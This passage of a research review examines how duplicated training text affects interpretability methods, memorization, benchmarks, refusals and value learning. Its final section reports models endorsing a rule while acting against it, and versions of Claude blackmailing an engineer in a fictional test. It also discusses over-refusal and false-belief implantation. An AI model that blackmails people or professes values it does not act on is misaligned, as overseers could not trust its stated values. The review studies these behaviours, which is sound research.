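The closest thing to a check for copies among activating examples is in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025). They compared pairs of examples that activated the same latent and found that only 3.7% shared five or more tokens in a row. In the licence example, 153 of the 190 possible pairs (81%) are copies. At most about 5% of the latents they checked could have that high a share of copies and still give 3.7% overall.

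However, they searched only 2 million tokens, and a larger sample would contain more copies of any given passage. They also left out latents with fewer than 15 examples and latents that often stopped responding when the text was shortened. This excluded 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs, which had a million latents each. A latent that responds to one position in one licence would probably have been excluded.

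### One neuron, three readings

A feature's description can mislead even without duplicated text if all the examples come from one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. BERT turned each sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each position as a neuron. They then read the ten sentences from each corpus that most activated a given neuron.

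For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets described events on particular dates, such as an air battle in September 1940, and those from the novels described characters taking out objects such as a document or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these corpora could have given the neuron a clear but misleading description.

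To test how general this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 neurons, but in 14% of 29 random sets. They also found one in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions in the vector space, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role. Across the four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

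Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. Each corpus occupies its own region of the vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction differ between corpora. Sentences close together in the space tend to be similar, so the top ten usually have something in common. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Duplicates do not seem to be the main cause of the illusion. The Quora lists for all 768 neurons had 7,680 places in total but only 4,551 different sentences, and one question about a rap lyric appeared in 56 lists. But these repeats were spread across different neurons' lists, whereas in the licence example one latent's list contains many copies. The illusion also persisted when the team removed the most unusual 10% of sentences. A corpus full of copies would be an extreme case of a narrow corpus, but the study did not test one.

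Some patterns did hold across corpora. The team checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activity. In any single corpus, it did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four corpora, but that is still far more than expected by chance.

### Do descriptions hold up on other text?

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion, partly because each neuron's strongest examples came from at least two parts of The Pile. This check is useful, but a neuron that responds to the text of one licence could pass it, since the same licence can appear in both source code and programming forums.

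The nearest thing to a modern replication is by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored SAE latents from two language models on The Pile, C4, Wikipedia and source code. To measure whether a latent kept its score, they used the intraclass correlation

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance between latents and σ²_within is the variance of one latent's scores across corpora. It is 1 if every latent always gets the same score, and they treat values below 0.5 as poor. Across the four corpora, it was 0.03 and 0.16 for simulation in the two models and 0.15 and 0.41 for detection. Average scores hid this instability. In the smaller model, the average detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69.

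Some of the change in scores may be legitimate, because a latent for code should score differently on Wikipedia. That explanation is less convincing for The Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. With simulation scoring, the ten best latents on The Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict.

Much of the instability could also be sampling noise, because simulation scores agreed no better between random draws from the same corpus, with correlations slightly below zero. The descriptions stayed similar by automatic measures, unlike the readings of neuron 221, although any two short descriptions may score as similar on these measures. Copies could make random draws less consistent by reducing the number of distinct examples, but van der Ben and colleagues did not measure this.

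### When the test gives away the answer

Repetitive structure in the scoring test can cause a different problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. In active excerpts, the code that built these tests marked only tokens with at least 30% of the excerpt's peak activity. In inactive excerpts, it marked as many tokens as had any activity in an average active excerpt. For GPT-2, inactive excerpts therefore averaged 3.6 marks and active ones 1.9.

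A rule that counted marks without using the description or the text reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 when given the usual number of marks in inactive excerpts. A similar rule that wasn't given this number reached 0.905. The language models that had scored the descriptions reached 0.838.

The scoring models may not have used this clue. When Chen removed it and retested one of them, the average score did not change, and the study did not find that published rankings of latents were wrong. But because the clue was available, a score of 0.84 on these tests is weak evidence for a description. Chen recommends comparing each score with that of the best rule that ignores the description, and with the score for a description taken from another latent. Neither comparison would reveal duplicated text, because "software licence text" would easily beat both on a test full of licences.

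Random inactive examples also make a test too easy. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports a set of annotations in which 101 latents shared the description "plural nouns". An SAE with a separate latent for each word of a warranty could have the same problem. The description "licence text" would distinguish each latent's activating examples from recipes and news, but not from those of the other latents. The paper proposes taking inactive examples from text that activates similar latents, which would make a vague description less likely to pass.

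### The same leak in linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's activation. Researchers train it on some examples and test it on the rest. Suppose a passage has R copies and each example has an 80% chance of going into the training set. The chance that a copy in the test set has at least one twin in the training set is

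1 − 0.2^(R−1)

which is 80% for two copies and 99.8% for five. The probe can then succeed by matching the passage, even if it has learned nothing about the property.

When near-duplicates with opposite labels are split between the training and test sets, they lower a probe's test accuracy instead of raising it. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained probes on pairs of passages that differed only in whether they gave a correct or wrong answer to a question. A random split often put one passage in the training set and its near-duplicate in the test set, and accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance. Keeping each pair together raised it to 56%.

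Chance, as well as copied text, can produce a good score. On another small set of examples, Yen found that random directions scored AUCs from 0.09 to 0.91 at the last layer. A probe would need to score above 0.91 there to show that it had found more than a random direction could.

Whether two texts from the same template count as a leak depends on the task. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, treats two order forms with the same layout but different details as duplicates because the task is to recognise the type of document. Similarly, a probe for legal language could do well just by recognising a standard notice. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) guards against this by keeping all sentences from one template context on the same side of the split.

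Even with a clean split, a probe may not have found the intended property. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained probes to tell models fine-tuned on correct answers from models fine-tuned on wrong ones. Keeping examples from the same question on the same side of the split lowered the AUC by at most 0.02. But the AUC fell almost to chance when the questions were paraphrased, so the probes had relied heavily on wording.

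### Massive activations distort SAE scores

SAE researchers also judge a whole dictionary by how well it rebuilds the model's activations, and individual latents by how much the model's loss rises without them. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that massive activations can make both measures misleading. These huge entries can put up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations along a single direction. The problem comes from this dominant structure rather than from duplicates as such, and deduplicating the text would probably not fix it because massive activations hardly change with the input.

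If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, the total share that an SAE fails to explain is

u_total = w · u_dominant + (1 − w) · u_rest

where u_dominant and u_rest are the unexplained shares along that direction and everywhere else. In Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs rebuilt the dominant direction almost perfectly and failed to explain 33% of the rest. But the rest was only about 0.1% of the variance, so the SAEs appeared to explain 99.96% of the total.

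The ranking of latents was also unreliable. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. TopK SAEs limit how many latents are active but not how strongly, so many different groups of latents can combine to rebuild the dominant direction. The latents in a group also point partly in other directions, but these parts cancel out. Removing one latent stops them from cancelling and damages the model's predictions, which makes that latent look important. Adding a penalty on how strongly latents activate raised the share of matched latents in GPT-2's top 50 from 6% to 95%.

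Delisle and Tan instead recommend removing the dominant direction before training the SAE and adding it back to the SAE's output. In affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that had a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The dictionary as a whole did not become much more consistent, since only 44–68% of all latents had a match. Two Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction held 70% and 78% of the variance, did not have the original problem.

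### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to group near-duplicate examples and keep one from each group before dividing the examples between description and scoring. No published study appears to have done this and compared the resulting descriptions with the usual ones. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) comes close by showing its judge ten contexts from ten different documents, but different documents can contain the same licence text.

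The usual Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.8 is too strict for short excerpts. A 32-token excerpt contains 28 overlapping runs of five tokens, and changing one token in the middle alters five of them. The two versions then share 23 of 33 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.70, so they would be treated as different texts. Edit similarity works better, since 31 of the 32 tokens match. Excerpts should also be aligned on the token where the feature activates, because two copies can start at different points in the same licence.

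Keeping one example per group of duplicates discards information about frequency, and a latent that responds only to one licence would be left with a single example. Researchers could therefore report the effective number of examples and two scores, one counting every copy and the other counting each group once. A large gap between the scores would show that the result depends heavily on copies.

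Sampling examples from all levels of activity also helps. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on only the strongest examples were specific but missed much of a latent's weaker activity. Examples from every level gave broader descriptions, which were sometimes too vague to be useful. The sample can still contain copies of the same text, because different words in a licence can activate a latent to different degrees, so the same licence could supply examples at every level.

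Researchers can also test latents on newly written text. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a latent's activating examples and asked for ten similar texts. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts. Human judges could not distinguish most of the texts that failed to activate a latent from real examples, so the latent was usually at fault rather than the text. This test could reveal a latent that responds only to one licence's exact wording. It is less likely to reveal that a description is too narrow, because a model shown 18 licences will mostly write more licences.

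A second corpus can do that, as the BERT study showed. It has to contain the kind of text the description covers, or a low score will mean little. Researchers should also compare scores for individual latents. Paulo and colleagues found that average scores barely depended on whether the examples came from the SAE's own training corpus, but van der Ben's team found that individual scores can change a lot even when the average is stable.

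Searching thousands of latents for a link to some property creates a further risk, since some will appear related to it by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial version of a latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no information about the property beyond what the real latents contain. A classifier then uses the real latents and the knockoffs together, and each latent gets the score

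W = |β| − |β̃|

where β is the classifier's weight on the latent and β̃ is its weight on the knockoff. A useless latent is equally likely to score above or below zero, so the number of scores below −t estimates how many of those above t are false discoveries. The method sets t so that this estimate, plus one, is at most a chosen share of the selected latents.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in a small Pythia model, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. With a target of 10% false discoveries, it selected 129 latents. The latents it didn't select may still be related to sentiment, although Enkhbayar treats that 75% as noise.

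The guarantee also depends on the knockoffs' assumption that latent activity follows a bell curve, which is a poor fit for latents that are usually zero. Choosing the most active latents in advance ruled out rare ones and may have favoured latents for common boilerplate. The method treats examples as independent, so duplicated examples would make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Knockoffs test whether a latent is related to a property, not whether its description is correct.

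### Finding stock phrases on purpose

An SAE's sensitivity to repeated text is useful if the aim is to find that text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used one to search training data for unwanted patterns. They ran documents through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of 65,536 latents were active in each. They then looked for latents that occurred together unusually often, using normalised pointwise mutual information:

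NPMI(i, j) = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j))] / −log p(i, j)

Here p(i) is the share of documents in which latent i is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which both i and j are. The result is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that always occur together. They ignored latents with similar descriptions to avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

In 10,000 examples used to fine-tune Tulu 3, an open chatbot model, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts were linked to latents for "hope" in the answers. Reading the examples revealed the stock phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data.

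The team then gave Tulu 3 new prompts to test whether it had learned the habit. It used the phrase in answers to mathematics problems, particularly ones with several parts and a character in the story. It sometimes also used the phrase for coding problems with these two properties, even though the phrase had come from mathematics data. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chatbot built on the same base model, never used it.

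Document-level deduplication would probably have missed this phrase because the surrounding answers differed. A simple count of repeated phrases could have found it, but would not have shown which prompts triggered it. The team also asked a language model to look for correlations in the same data, and it did not find the link. The SAE method still needs a suitable latent with an accurate description, but Jiang and colleagues could check the lead by reading the original examples and testing the finished model.

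## Does deduplication change behaviour that matters for safety?

Deduplication makes a model much less likely to reproduce its training text, which matters for privacy and copyright. Its effect on other behaviour is less clear. In the most direct comparison, removing duplicates made some models more biased about gender and others less. Duplicates also affect safety measurements, because a model can score well on test questions that were in its training data.

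### Less copying of training text

Lee and colleagues trained one model on C4 as published, one on a version with near-duplicate documents removed, and one on a version with repeated passages of 50 tokens or more cut. Each model then generated 100,000 samples of up to 512 tokens without a prompt. They counted a token as copied if it was part of a 50-token run that also occurs in the training data.

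| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | Copied tokens after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The paper describes this as a tenfold reduction, though the figure ranges from 6-fold to 14-fold depending on the method and the number of passes. The deduplicated models predicted unique web pages about as well as the ordinary model did.

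Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used two of these models to test a privacy attack in which the attacker generates a lot of text and then tries to pick out the parts that come from the training data. In a million samples, the ordinary model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data. The model trained without repeated passages reproduced 68,090, about 21 times fewer. Both teams tested the same models, so the second result doesn't independently confirm the first.

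The drop is so large because the rate at which a model reproduces a passage rises much faster than the number of copies in its training data. In other models that Kandpal and colleagues tested, a passage with 10 training copies appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Deleting nine of the ten copies should therefore cut the expected leakage of that passage by about 99.9%.

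For the second stage of the attack, the team tried three ways of recognising copied passages. All three performed close to chance on passages that occurred once in the training data. Deduplication lowered the AUC of two of them, from 0.76 to 0.67 and from 0.86 to 0.68. The third compares the model's perplexity on a passage with another model's, and its AUC hardly changed (0.88 and 0.87). The deduplicated model leaked far less, but an attacker could still recognise much of what it did leak.

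### What still leaks

A prompt can lead a deduplicated model to copy training text that it would rarely write unprompted. Lee and colleagues gave their models the first 32 tokens of various pages. When the page had duplicates in the training data, the model trained without deduplication wrote nearly the true continuation more than 40% of the time. The deduplicated models also copied more from pages that had duplicates in the original corpus than from unique ones. Carlini and colleagues studied the same models and suggested that the filters had missed some copies, because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text is imperfect.

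Later open models still reproduce training text. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro collected 20,000 memorised passages from each of two Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, could complete many of its training documents, especially licences, from the first 25 tokens.

Personal details are a particular problem because they can recur in documents that are otherwise unique. Joshi and Smith (2025), in *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, fine-tuned a model on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, in which one address appeared 879 times. When they gave the model 16,000 prompts from ordinary web pages, it produced about 75 of the 24,480 Enron addresses, on average over the course of training.

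Removing email headers that contained repeated addresses cut this by about 69%. Keeping the first occurrence of each address and replacing later ones with invented addresses cut it by about 81%. Perplexity rose by 24% with the first method and 6% with the second, perhaps because the second left the emails' structure intact. But the paper names two different test sets for perplexity, so it is unclear what kind of text the models got worse at predicting.

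Commercial models can leak much longer texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes attempts to extract eleven copyrighted books from four commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced at least 94% of each of four books, two copyrighted and two out of copyright. The test allowed small differences in wording.

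Outsiders can't tell how much deduplication reduced this leakage, because the developers don't publish their training data. Famous books probably recur online in excerpts and slightly different editions, which are hard to filter out completely.

*Position* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the danger of models reciting their training data, particularly for text that appeared fewer than four times. Kandpal and colleagues' results support this for passages that are truly rare. But an exact count can miss thousands of near-duplicates, and Shilov and colleagues found that these also help a model memorize a passage. Leakage also doesn't have to be word for word. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that outsiders can recover data used in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and argues that removing exact duplicates doesn't address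 the whole risk.

### The Pythia pairs

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, once on The Pile and once on a version without near-duplicate documents. This is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on deduplication, because researchers can compare the two models of each size on any behaviour.

However, the pairs differ in more than deduplication. Every model trained on about 300 billion tokens. The original Pile has 334 billion, so the ordinary models didn't quite finish one pass. The deduplicated version has only 207 billion, so those models made

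300 / 207 ≈ 1.45

passes and saw almost half of their documents twice. In other words, the developers removed duplicates and then repeated much of what was left. The repeats were not exact, because the developers joined documents end to end before cutting them into training sequences. As *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out, the second pass contained the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences.

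In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) ran both sets of models through the 32-token test for memorized text. The ordinary model with 12 billion weights completed 1.62% of sequences exactly, and the deduplicated models memorized only slightly less. The team suggests that the extra half pass through the training data offset the benefit of deduplication.

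Kandpal and colleagues' results suggest that the extra half pass isn't the whole explanation. They found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how much a small model copied. At that rate, training for 1.45 passes instead of one would increase copying about 1.8-fold, which could offset a twofold benefit from deduplication but not a tenfold one. The estimate is rough because they measured unprompted copying.

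The kind of duplication probably matters too. Most duplicate groups in The Pile are far smaller than C4's largest clusters, and document-level deduplication doesn't remove boilerplate shared by otherwise different documents.

A cleaner comparison is possible because the developers saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps. After 98,000 steps, each model had trained on about 206 billion tokens, and the deduplicated ones hadn't begun their second pass. Comparing the pairs at that point would remove the difference in passes but still leave differences in subject matter, since The Pile's builders had repeated some sources on purpose and deduplication partly undid that.

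### Gender bias in the pairs

*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) compares gender bias in the finished models using pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun's gender. The researchers removed sentences containing words that The Pile associates strongly with one gender, so a fair model should give both versions similar probabilities. A pair counts as neutral if the model makes neither sentence more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

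This table shows how the percentage of neutral pairs changed with deduplication on three of the five sentence sets. Positive numbers mean less bias. ChatGPT wrote the first set, and the other two come from established tests of stereotypes about occupations.

| Weights | Short ChatGPT sentences (3,701 pairs) | WinoBias (409 pairs) | Winogender (107 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | +6.7 | +7.8 | +2.8 |
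| 160 million | −1.4 | −1.5 | −3.7 |
| 410 million | −17.1 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| 1.4 billion | −5.5 | −3.7 | −18.7 |
| 2.8 billion | +4.6 | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| 6.9 billion | +6.5 | −3.9 | +9.4 |
| 12 billion | −11.7 | −1.5 | +1.9 |

Across all five sets, deduplication reduced bias in 14 of 35 comparisons and increased it in 21, with an average change of −1.3 percentage points. The changes follow no clear pattern by model size. In Winogender, the smallest set, a change of 1.9 points corresponds to only two sentence pairs. A shortage of test items can't explain the large changes on the ChatGPT sentences, but chance differences between training runs could, because each model was trained only once.

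The direction of bias also depended on the test, and deduplication strengthened the bias in both directions. On the short ChatGPT sentences, the ordinary model with 12 billion weights favoured the feminine version more often than the masculine one by 21 percentage points, and deduplication widened that gap to 49 points. On WinoBias, the same model favoured the masculine version, and deduplication widened the gap from 55 to 72 points.

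Changing the pronouns in training text had a clearer effect than deduplication. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues retrained some Pythia models with most pronouns made feminine in the last 7% or 21% of training, and gender bias fell on a benchmark chosen to measure it. Deduplication is less targeted because it changes how often all kinds of text appear, not what the text says about men and women.

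The pairs barely differed in other tests. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues found no clear benefit from deduplication on standard language benchmarks. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) put both 410-million-weight models in the same class in its test of repetitive behaviour. According to the paper, this is weak evidence that duplicates don't matter, partly because of the second pass. Hernandez and colleagues found that repetition does most harm within a certain range of repeat counts, and The Pile's duplicates may fall outside it. There appears to be no published comparison of toxicity or truthfulness in these pairs.

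### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark is supposed to measure how a model handles questions it hasn't seen. If some of the questions were in its training data, it can do well on them by remembering the answers. Suppose that a share c of the questions leaked, and that the model's accuracy is a_leaked on those and a_new on the rest. Its score is then too high by

c · (a_leaked − a_new)

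For example, if 10% of the harmful requests in a safety test appeared in the training data with refusals, a model might refuse 98% of those and 70% of the others. Its overall score would be 72.8%, which is 2.8 points too high. If the requests appeared with harmful answers instead, the score could be too low.

Lee and colleagues measured this effect on ordinary text and found that 4.6% of C4's validation examples, which researchers use to test models, had a near-duplicate in its training data. For RealNews it was 14.4%. Transformer-XL, an older model trained on the news sentences in LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on test sentences with a near-duplicate in the training data and 23.6 on unique ones. Its overall perplexity was 21.8, about 8% better than on the unique sentences.

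Removing duplicates within a training corpus doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves one copy of each leaked question. Developers also have to compare the training data with the test. When Lee and colleagues found the same text in both, they deleted it from the training data and kept it in the test. Near-duplicates matter too, since a model may still recognise a question with a changed name or number.

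A model can also do better on a benchmark by becoming familiar with its format. EleutherAI, an open research group, tuned a model on a suite of benchmarks that included ETHICS, a set of moral questions. Accuracy apparently rose from 25% to 80% on the virtue section but stayed at 50% on the utilitarianism section. In the virtue section, four out of five character traits don't fit the scenario they are paired with, so a model that always answered "no" would score 80%. The higher score is therefore little evidence that the model had learned anything about virtue.

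Deduplication can't fix flaws in the test questions. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that superficial features of the wording often gave away the true answer in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models choose true answers over common misconceptions. The researchers removed pairs of answers until an automatic classifier that used only these features did barely better than chance, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. A difference between two models' scores on the original test could therefore come partly from how they respond to wording.

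### Stock refusals

Post-training data often contains many refusals with nearly the same wording, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Training on these refusals could teach a model to recognise harmful requests, or merely to refuse any request that contains certain words. The latter would cause over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

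The training loss suggests that the wording itself matters little once the model has learned it. Suppose a refusal is 12 tokens long. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.5 and each of the others 0.99, the total loss is

−log 0.5 − 11 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80

so 86% of the loss is on the first token, where the model chooses between refusing and answering. Further copies of the sentence therefore mostly train the model on when to begin a refusal. What it learns depends largely on the requests that come before.

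Repeated requests could teach a model a crude rule, such as refusing any request that contains the word "kill". Suppose the training data includes 300 refused requests from a single template, "How do I kill" followed by a name. No other refused request contains "kill", but 20 harmless requests that were answered do, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program. Requests containing "kill" are then refused 300 times out of 320, or 94% of the time. If deduplication keeps only one request from the template, this falls to 1 in 21, or 5%.

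That might reduce over-refusal but also make the model more willing to answer real threats. It would also cut the number of refusals from 1,000 to 701, which could make the model refuse less often whatever the wording. An experiment that only removed near-duplicates couldn't separate these effects, and it would leave most stock refusals in place because the sentences are short and the conversations around them differ.

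Models can use stock phrases outside the setting where they learned them. Tulu 3, for example, carried "I hope it is correct" over from mathematics to coding problems. A model might similarly learn to refuse requests based on their surface features. But the phrase didn't determine whether Tulu 3 answered the question, so this example is only indirect evidence about refusals.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

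None of these deduplication experiments measured deception, compliance with harmful requests or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A fair test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without duplicates. Both models would also need the same post-training, since most of these behaviours are easiest to observe in a chatbot.

Both models should be trained on the same number of tokens, with new text replacing the deleted copies so that neither model needs a second pass over its data. *Train Once, Answer All* describes a careful version of this. The researchers chose 1,000 sequences that the model had memorized and replaced every training sequence containing an exact copy of one with other text. They also checked that data added for other experiments didn't reintroduce the copies.

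Text that replaces removed duplicates should come from the same sources and cover the same topics. If a forum supplies 5% of the original corpus but half of its posts are duplicates, deduplication reduces its share to about 2.5%. A change in sycophancy might then come from having fewer forum arguments rather than less repetition. Adding new posts from the forum to keep its share at 5% would avoid confusing the two effects.

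Researchers also need a way to tell whether the kind of text they removed matters. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) shows one way to do this with small language models. Removing all toxic sentences, 3.4% of the corpus, significantly reduced bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance about as much but didn't reduce bias as much, so the smaller corpus alone couldn't explain the reduction in bias. A test of deduplication could likewise compare the original and deduplicated corpora with a third that has an equal amount of unique text removed.

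Equal compute and model size would make the comparison fairer, but a single pair of models still wouldn't be enough. The number of repeats that harms a model depends on its size, so the test should include several model sizes and repeat counts. It should also include several training runs for each condition, because the gender results changed direction so often from one model to the next.

The safety tests need plenty of questions as well. If two models each refuse about half of 500 different harmful requests, the difference between their refusal rates has a standard error of

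√(2 · 0.5 · 0.5 / 500) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

so a real difference of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. Giving both models the same requests would usually reduce this error. For refusals, the post-training data should also contain the same number of refusals in each condition, and the test should include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

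## Does repetition decide what a model learns about values?

Repeating a statement of values makes a model more likely to recite it, but there is little evidence that repetition makes the model act on it. In the most relevant experiments, varied restatements affected a wider range of answers than near-copies did, and a few examples of the desired behavior outweighed a huge amount of text describing it. Most of the evidence comparing copies with restatements concerns facts, so it applies to values only by analogy.

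### Reciting, endorsing and acting

Thousands of software projects include a code of conduct, often copied from a standard version. Suppose that one sentence in it tells maintainers to remove insulting comments. A model trained on thousands of copies could show what it has learned in different ways:

- **Reciting:** given the first half of the code, the model writes the rest word for word.
- **Endorsing:** asked whether maintainers should remove insults, the model says yes and presents this as its own view.
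- **Acting:** while moderating a project's forum, the model removes an insult, even though the project's most productive programmer wrote it.

Each copy of the code directly trains a model only to recite it, because the model can bring its loss on the code close to zero by memorizing the wording. That loss doesn't measure whether the model connects the code to the forum thread, which contains an insult but doesn't quote the code. Similarly, a model that can recite a software licence might still copy source code in breach of it.

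Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a model can also endorse a rule without acting on it. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. During midtraining, a stage between general pretraining and training as a chatbot, some models read documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares out work fairly, and others read about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 assignments in which both principles led to the same choice. When tested on assignments where the principles conflicted, a charter-trained model with 110 billion weights followed the charter 90% of the time.

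The team then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour the cheapest crew, and the rate fell to 13%. Those 164 examples contained at most 80,000 tokens (the paper also gives 45,000), while the midtraining contained 190 million, more than 2,000 times as many. The two versions of the model hardly differed in conversation. Both gave answers that showed knowledge of the charter's rules and stated a preference for following them over making a profit.

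In another experiment, the team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to imitate. A charter-trained model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The team couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was not applying them.

Results from Anthropic are more encouraging. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained versions of Claude on documents about its constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. They recognised that a model might memorize the constitution without adopting it, but models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed an engineer less often in a fictional test that tempted them to. Training on a large set of these documents, combined with stories about well-behaved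 AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

The correlation is weaker evidence than the drop in blackmail, because the models had read different amounts and mixtures of text. More documents could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character they could describe. Their later training didn't deliberately contradict the constitution, unlike the 164 examples, which contradicted the charter.

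### A thousand copies or a thousand restatements

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) provide early evidence on copies and restatements in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birth date, birth city and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. A 2023 companion paper with the same main title reports 9.7% accuracy when each person had one biography, and over 96.6% when each had five with different wording and the sentences in random order.

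Models trained on biographies in a single wording could reproduce them but couldn't use them to answer questions. Larger models and longer pretraining didn't fix this, so repeating the same wording more times evidently wasn't enough.

The reason seems to be where the model stores each fact. If a biography always gives the birth date just before the birth city, the model can predict the city from the name and date, but a question gives only the name. Using probes, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on a single wording of each biography spread the information across its words, while models trained on varied wordings stored nearly all of it at the person's name.

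However, models could sometimes answer questions about facts they had seen in only one wording. When the pretraining data included questions about half of the people, a model that had seen one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Models also answered questions about people with one biography more accurately when other people had several differently worded biographies. By analogy, a code of conduct with only one wording might still influence a model's choices if the corpus contains enough discussion of how people apply other codes.

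*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied restatement in a much larger model, with 70 billion weights. The researchers trained it to believe false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, using 40,000 machine-written documents for each claim. In one experiment, they kept the number of documents fixed and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. In the least varied set, all the documents paraphrased one description.

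Variety made little difference when the team asked about the claim directly, but it greatly improved performance on questions where the claim mattered only indirectly, such as one asking for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

The team also reduced the number of different documents while keeping the amount of training fixed, so the model saw each document more often. This did little to reduce belief in plausible claims. For one claim that plainly contradicted what the model already knew, the model expressed belief in 80% of its answers after seeing 40,000 documents once each, and in 50% after seeing 2,000 documents 20 times each. Even the smaller set stated the claim in 2,000 different documents, so this doesn't show what a single text seen thousands of times would do.

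These results suggest that restating a rule in many ways would help a model apply it in new situations. But a model can show it has learned a fact by answering correctly, whereas a value also has to guide its choices when other considerations conflict with it. The advantage of restatement might also shrink as models improve, since Kazdan and colleagues found that stronger models respond more similarly to texts with the same meaning.

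Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to teach a model compassion for animals. They generated documents from a template that varied the institution (50 options), subject area (40), document type (8) and style of reasoning (7). They deliberately repeated phrases such as "sentient beings" across these settings, and presented concern for welfare as part of competent work instead of telling the reader to care about animals. An 8-billion-weight model trained on about 3,000 of these documents scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for one trained on questions and answers.

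The comparison doesn't isolate repetition. The first model trained on about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the second on about 0.2 million, and the comparison included no version of the documents without the repeated phrases. The same language model wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have favoured phrasing like its own. The test also measured what models wrote about ethical problems, which is closer to endorsing a value than acting on it. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

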